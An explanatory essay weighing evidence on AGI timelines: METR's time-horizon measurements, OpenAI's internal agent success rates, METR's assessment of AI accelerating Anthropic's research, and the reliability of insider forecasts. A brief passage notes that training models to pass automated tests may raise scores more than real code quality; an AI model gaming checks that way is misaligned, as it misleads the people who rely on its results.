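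The critic expected workarounds such as retrieval and chains of prompts to be too rigid for a week-long project. Labs had vast amounts of ordinary text but very few records of people thinking through a problem for days, so they would need new techniques. The critic doubted that anyone would have them ready for everyday use by 2027.

Kokotajlo was largely right about coherence. Labs trained models to reason at length, and agents now write and debug a large share of the code at some companies. He was also right that the workarounds could accomplish a lot, since the memory OpenAI released with Astra consists of notes and search.

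The critic's point about data still holds, since few records of months-long work exist. The critic also suggested measuring progress by the length of task that a coding assistant completes 80% of the time. In September 2026 the best models managed about three hours on METR's tests, and that length would have to double nearly four times to reach a 40-hour week.

The 2026 experiments also show that a longer context window would not have fixed GPT-5.4's main problem. The model could find almost anything in a short document but solved fewer than three in ten of CL-bench's tasks. In 2023, it was still reasonable to think that models failed because they couldn't fit enough material in their context windows.

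Repeating the Kalamang test with a model like Astra would be an inexpensive way to see whether this has changed. One copy would get a dictionary, and another would get the same dictionary plus the grammatical explanations, but no translated sentences. If the explanations made a large difference, models would have started to learn from explanation. Amodei's argument depends on their doing this in every job that people teach by explaining.

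## Whether rising test performance carries over to whole jobs

Results on tests of learning from context are mixed, but METR's time horizons have risen for years with few interruptions. Many forecasts that AGI is a few years away rely on this trend. If it continues, the time horizon would reach a full year of human work between 2028 and 2031. However, the tasks METR uses are much tidier than a job, and OpenAI's agents do considerably worse on the work of OpenAI's researchers than the trend suggests.

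### How METR measures a time horizon

In early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (√(1 × 4)). If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

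An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) describes the curve it fits to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length for a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the formula gives 1/2), and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% has a *β* of about 0.84. It should complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks.

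A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps with only some of its failures.

### The trend to November 2026

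| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

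The first five rows come from METR (2026), published in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its method that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The last row includes the correction.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger task suite of January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, because the older suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024.

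In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its test suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Measuring a horizon requires tasks that the model fails, and few of METR's tasks were still too hard. None was longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it thinks 80% of its estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of four of the true length.

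Small changes to the data can move the highest horizon estimates a lot. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. METR also tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed. Its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, because the fitted curve no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks and became steeper.

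In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This may explain some of the fast growth since 2023. But the horizon grew twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, entirely above that easier range. On these estimates, it doubled every 3.3 months, or every five months if Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval.

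On 20 November, METR released a new version of the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand, since *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes them from The Information.

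They suggest that the trend has continued. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. In March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which called that forecast much too conservative. The November reading is close to the top of her range, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

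### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, May 2026 | 7.0 | 28 months: September 2028 | 49 months: June 2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 9.3 | 37 months: June 2029 | 65 months: October 2031 |
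| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 5.6 | 23 months: October 2028 | 40 months: March 2030 |

These dates are close to many of the insiders' forecasts, and the November reading hardly changes them. The growth rate matters more. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, the same calculation gave August 2031 if the horizon doubled every seven months and November 2028 if it doubled every four. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued at the time that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a reasonable reading of the seven-month trend, but growth has since been closer to a doubling every four months.

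A 2,000-hour horizon would still not mean AI could do a year of someone's job. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. An accountant's year consists largely of short tasks, so AI might be able to do most of them with a shorter horizon. But the accountant also learns which clients send late invoices and which need a phone call, and METR deliberately leaves that kind of knowledge out of its tasks.

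A two-hour task on METR's scale is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would often be much faster, and Naam mentions an estimate of up to ten times faster in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If an experienced employee is ten times faster, AI has to handle twenty-hour tasks on METR's scale to match two hours of that employee's work. That adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

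### What half the time is worth

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He also points out that METR's suite leaves plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. We can use METR's curve to estimate how much difference the higher thresholds make.

| Success rate | Task length in May 2026 | Task length when the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
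|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 388 hours, or about ten weeks |
| 90% | 1.2 hours | 148 hours, or nearly four weeks |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 9 hours |

The last column assumes the curve keeps its shape. If it does, a model with even odds of completing a year-long task could complete only about a day's work with 99% reliability. The 99% row is a rough guide at best, because METR says it would need many more tasks to measure that level. METR does expect higher success rates to follow a similar trend, in which case models would still meet stricter requirements, but later.

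How much reliability a job needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do and how easily someone can catch them. A programmer can throw away code that fails its tests, so a coding agent that succeeds half the time may save a lot of effort. An agent that pays suppliers needs to be right almost every time, because checking each payment would take about as long as making it.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real work. Few of the tasks penalise a single mistake heavily or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involves dealing with other agents. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that at work it may be unclear which task needs doing, and that colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

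### Tasks that are hard to check

Amodei's one technical doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as writing a novel. METR's original suite can't test such work because it includes only tasks that a program can score. Labs can use the same kind of automatic scoring in reinforcement learning, so the suite favours the abilities that are easiest to train.

In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked part of it. A project's maintainers may refuse to merge code that passes every test. This matters for the forecast because training a model to pass tests may improve its scores more than its code.

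The new test includes work that requires more judgement. In one task, models designed evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff rated the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgement. Both articles rely on other news outlets, and they may not be describing the same threshold. Either way, the models' judgement seems to have improved within a year but still falls short of what METR's staff need.

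That improvement would support Amodei more if it came from training on tasks that are easy to check than if labs had paid experts to grade thousands of research proposals and trained models on the grades. To tell which had happened, a lab would have to keep one kind of work out of a model's training and see whether the model still improved at it. METR can't do this from outside the labs. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the new test, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

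To test whether its trend is specific to software, METR also applied a rougher version of its method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth in these areas, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI can handle tasks only a hundredth as long in one area as in software, that area is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years at one doubling every four months and nearly four years at one every seven. Most jobs include work from several such areas, and the slowest-improving one could determine when AI can do the whole job.

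### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies that use their own agents have begun to publish how often those agents succeed on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to its September report, estimates how often agents succeeded on tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. The last column below shows the success rates that METR's curve predicts for a model with a 16-hour horizon.

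| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Prediction from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 81% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 71% |

OpenAI's agents improved quickly but did much worse than predicted, even though October's best models had time horizons well above 16 hours. Some of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. Researchers sometimes ask for ambiguous or impossible things, and they may hand over harder work as the agents get better, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's researchers also know their projects well, so a task that takes one of them three hours might take METR's contractors far longer.

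Naam argues from figures like these that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that AI at OpenAI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

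Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two sets of percentages gives rough estimates of the time horizon. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is only slightly slower than on METR's test. The 80% horizon hardly moved, going from 13 minutes to 16. People can therefore use the same data to argue that progress on real work is rapid or that it has almost stalled, depending on how much reliability they want.

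If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. The 80% horizon would take about 20 years, but that estimate is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the estimate would fall to about six years, even though the result was worse. Two data points are therefore a poor basis for a forecast. The 50% estimate is much more stable because it is closer to the success rates OpenAI observed.

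The two measures can also be compared by date. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were about as good at real tasks as o3 had been at METR's tasks in April 2025, so performance on real work was about 18 months behind the test. In March 2026, it was about 13 months behind. Naam is probably right that the gap has widened, but the delay is still small compared with the decades that separate some of the forecasts.

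Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

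The agents did better at messages to colleagues than at code, even though code can be tested and messages can't. This doesn't fit the idea that AI is good at whatever is easy to check. The tasks may have differed in length, and people may accept an adequate message more readily than adequate code. But the results suggest that whether a task can be verified in principle is a poor guide to how well an agent will do it inside a large, unfamiliar system.

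### How long the trend can last

The extrapolation also assumes that companies can afford to keep improving their models at the same rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning (RL) will soon become much more expensive to scale. He estimated from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that a given improvement took either about 10,000 times as much RL training or 100 times as much computing while the model was answering.

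RL was cheap to expand at first because it was a tiny part of the training budget. If it accounts for 1%, ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, ten times as much RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. On this view, the rapid growth since 2024 came partly from a one-time opportunity to expand RL cheaply. Letting a model think for longer is the cheaper way to improve its performance, but the company pays for that every time someone uses the model, while it pays for training only once.

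METR's November reading shows no slowdown yet. Ord could still be right, because his argument is about what happens after RL has become a large share of spending. But better algorithms could reduce the amount of RL needed, as they have for pretraining.

Agents are already expensive to run. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price, but an ordinary employer would not.

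METR has tried to measure when agents stop being good value. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and METR put the models' expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

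Agents were therefore better value than people only on small budgets. The contest is a hard test because 77 earlier records had already used up the easy ideas. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Still, a long time horizon is less useful to an employer if the agent costs more than the person it would replace.

Computing power is also unlikely to keep growing at its recent rate much beyond 2030, and 80,000 Hours argues that the number of AI researchers can't either. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, before a slowdown mattered. A slowdown would have more effect on forecasts that assume slower doubling. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2029 and every 14 months after that, it would reach 2,000 hours in the summer of 2033 instead of October 2031.

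AI could offset such limits by speeding up its own development, and METR found that this was already happening at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

### Developers with and without AI

Success rates don't measure how much time AI saves, because someone has to write the instructions and check the results. In 2025 METR ran a trial to measure this directly. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

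The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with it, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. The models of the time had horizons of about an hour on METR's tests, so they should have been able to do many of the tasks. But the developers already knew their code extremely well, and the models had to start without that knowledge. The same difference in context makes METR's time horizons hard to apply to an established employee.

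The trial was small and covered people unusually likely to beat an AI model at their own work. Its result is also out of date. In a follow-up that began later in 2025, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These estimates probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most. METR decided it had to change the experiment's design.

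OpenAI's researchers also value their agents highly. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. This suggests a large benefit, but participants in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points. OpenAI has also recorded increases in measurable research activity, but TechRadar notes that these do not by themselves establish faster scientific progress. A new randomised trial could measure the benefit properly, but its organisers would have to find enough people willing to do half their work without AI.

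## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AGI could arrive within a few years even if longer context never replaces experience and human researchers at the labs don't solve continual learning soon, because AI systems might solve it themselves. Patel came to accept this argument in November 2026, and it is also the main reason Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when AGI will arrive.

Two reports from November 2026 show how much AI was speeding up research inside the leading labs. The pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in a year, while a similar measure at OpenAI was rising only about a sixth faster than the industry's earlier trend.

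### When a speed-up feeds itself

A better AI system makes research faster, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each new discovery takes more work than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if the speedup from AI outweighs the added work.

Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each improvement makes research 50% faster. The table shows how many months each improvement takes, depending on how quickly the work gets harder.

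| Improvement | Each takes 30% more work than the last | Each takes 70% more work than the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Third | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Fourth | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| Fifth | 6.8 | 19.8 |

In the middle column, each wait is about 13% shorter than the one before. If that continued forever, an infinite number of improvements would fit into 90 months, though a real system would reach some limit first. In the last column, progress slows even though researchers work much faster with AI than they would without it. AI can therefore greatly speed up researchers' work without causing an intelligence explosion.

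Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out which column is closer to reality. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and their estimate has three steps:

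1. Algorithms have improved enough to cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, while research effort has tripled each year. A 15% increase in effort therefore goes with algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
2. Algorithms that are 15% more efficient add about one point to a model's ECI score.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%, because that is enough to produce the next point.

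Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated how much more productive they were.

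METR researcher Kwa (2026) instead estimated the gain from how much code Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. He concluded that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

These figures suggest that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, but this depends heavily on the first step. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms across the whole training process improve tenfold a year, not threefold. That figure would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents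 had grown 100-fold in six months.

The gain per point is probably also rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate how much the newest models help. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Why a fast start could stall

Even if the loop sustains itself at first, it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which could make growth speed up temporarily and then slow.

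For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by 45%. Even if the first process became free, the total would fall by only half. Some processes also have a natural limit. Software that already uses chips at 50% of their theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

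Two of Erdil's doubts also apply here. He argues that AI researchers would need chips for their experiments and that some better algorithms work only at large scale. Experiments already used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the rest.

None of these arguments shows when a limit would take effect. Five years' worth of progress in one year would move most forecast dates for AGI much earlier, even if progress then stalled.

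### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment of a lab's research. Four of its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, says they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithms, staff surveys and counts of code, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

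Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, and judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

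The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate.

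METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though it considered this number very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

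That is far less than Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered them quickly and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait as long for an experiment to finish.

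Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and makes few contributions entirely by itself, but METR saw signs that this would soon change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

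METR also looked for limits that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including a lack of new algorithms, computing power or data, and found no evidence of a significant one. This is some evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments will soon hold AI researchers back, but METR changed its mind about the limits several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in its conclusion.

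### How far the Anthropic result can be trusted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it access to their models.

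METR's earlier work suggests that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

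A more serious problem is that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, which METR warns may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. But METR's figure could underestimate future progress if automating more research tasks speeds up AI development further.

The acceleration may instead be due to the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and concluded that reasoning models had driven it. However, METR's comparison period ran until October 2025, well after those models appeared, so their arrival alone can't easily explain a further doubling. Continued growth in RL could explain more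 of it.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

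Her reading is plausible but not certain. The 1.9 figure is slightly below 2, and the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate, whereas METR used the average over a period that may have been slow. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to the policy.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI published its study on 18 November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI used an internal version of the ECI and found that its best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That rate was 17% higher than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024, compared with Anthropic's 90% increase.

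The two percentages measure slightly different things. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas this calculation compares OpenAI with the best models from any company over an overlapping period. If OpenAI had been improving by less than 14 points per year before August 2025, its acceleration relative to its own past would be greater than 17%. The companies also use different versions of the index, and Anthropic's figure includes models it finished training only weeks earlier.

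Still, if OpenAI's rate had doubled, the increase would probably have been visible. If Anthropic's earlier rate was close to Epoch's 14 points, its recent rate would be about 27 points a year, well above OpenAI's 16.4. Either AI is helping Anthropic much more than it is helping OpenAI, or something else explains much of Anthropic's increase. For example, Anthropic may have improved its data or its RL, or caught up in areas where its models used to be weak.

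OpenAI's inputs grew much faster than its results. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model.

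A delay may explain part of the difference. An agent that helps with an experiment in September can't improve a model that finished training in August, so the benefits of the recent growth in agent use may not appear until 2027. Much of the additional agent work may also have little value. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents produce "AI slop", which people have to check closely before using it in larger experiments.

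The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI said this coincided with wider use of Codex and more available computing power. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI. OpenAI also warned that tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time and slow overall progress.

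Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts of an imminent explosion are wrong. He says he uses little from Anthropic because it has not released figures of the same detail and quality. His conclusion therefore fits OpenAI, where the measured acceleration is smaller, but could be wrong about Anthropic.

### What forecasters made of it

Many forecasters had not expected a result as large as METR's. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a related forecast from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% probability, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

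The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, has long expected AI research to be the first major job that AI transforms. The project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, and Mowshowitz says the speed-up METR found was several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But not all the project's members expected events to follow that schedule. In June 2025, one co-author answered Patel with a date of late 2028.

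Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying in November 2026 that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". "After all" suggests that he had come to expect a later date. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the project published new forecasts in response to METR's assessment. He disagrees with the project about when AI will be able to fully automate AI research, and puts the chance of this happening in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". The disagreement is fairly small, since Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation in 2027 was only slightly more likely than not.

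Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said that much faster gains were likely within a year or two, as AI began to automate AI research the way it had already automated mathematics. He co-invented a widely used method of training models from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He thought nearly full automation was plausible by that year's end.

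Cotra wrote that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic took 24 months, from October 2023 to October 2025, to make as much progress as it made in the following 12 months. If the time needed for that much progress kept halving, the next three rounds would take six months, three months and six weeks, and all future rounds together would take a year.

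But the same two intervals fit a future in which every round takes 12 months. AI would have made research twice as fast, and the growing difficulty of new discoveries would then cancel out any further help. The halving is also too optimistic if, as METR believes, other causes contributed to the first speed-up, because those causes may not repeat. A third round that took eight months would point towards compounding, but only if staff and computing power weren't growing fast enough to explain it.

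More data could help separate these possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns is how fast algorithms are improving inside the labs. Mowshowitz reports that in late November OpenAI published figures showing how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If labs also published how much computing power each model used, outsiders could estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

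### Whether faster research would find the missing methods

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help with work across the economy. The acceleration requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could become excellent at making training cheaper and raising benchmark scores while remaining poor at learning an unfamiliar job, perhaps because nobody has the data to train it for such jobs.

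They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. While trying to raise benchmark scores, an AI system might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and update their weights during use. Such algorithms would supply much of what Patel and Sutton think is missing. Discovering them would take a different kind of research from making existing software run faster, because nobody yet knows which experiments would lead to them.

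OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea, although AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the study, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

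These are a few people's recollections, and good ideas often come out of conversations where it is hard to tell who thought of what. But the recollections suggest that AI began to contribute some ideas in one area of research in the two months between the models. None of the examples is a new way of learning on the job. OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one pretraining researcher was not at all sure this would last.

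## How far to trust forecasts from people inside the labs

Only OpenAI's own researchers could say how much AI had contributed to the ideas behind its newest models. Access to such information is the best reason to give insiders' forecasts extra weight. But labs attract people who already expect AGI soon, and the companies benefit when investors expect it too.

### What insiders can see

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that outsiders couldn't yet use. Its staff knew how well those models performed and how much they helped with research. One such fact can change a forecast a lot. In the title of a post that Wiblin lists, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Claude Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. People at the company were much better placed than he was to check whether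 it had.

Insiders' advantage over the public shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. Labs compete for customers, so they tend to release a strong model within months. Someone who has already used a model due out next spring knows more than the public about 2027, but not much more about 2032.

Insiders also disagree with one another. Ege Erdil and Demis Hassabis both work at Google DeepMind, yet their forecasts for AGI are more than a decade apart. They define AGI differently, but if unreleased results settled when it will arrive, people with access to those results should agree more closely.

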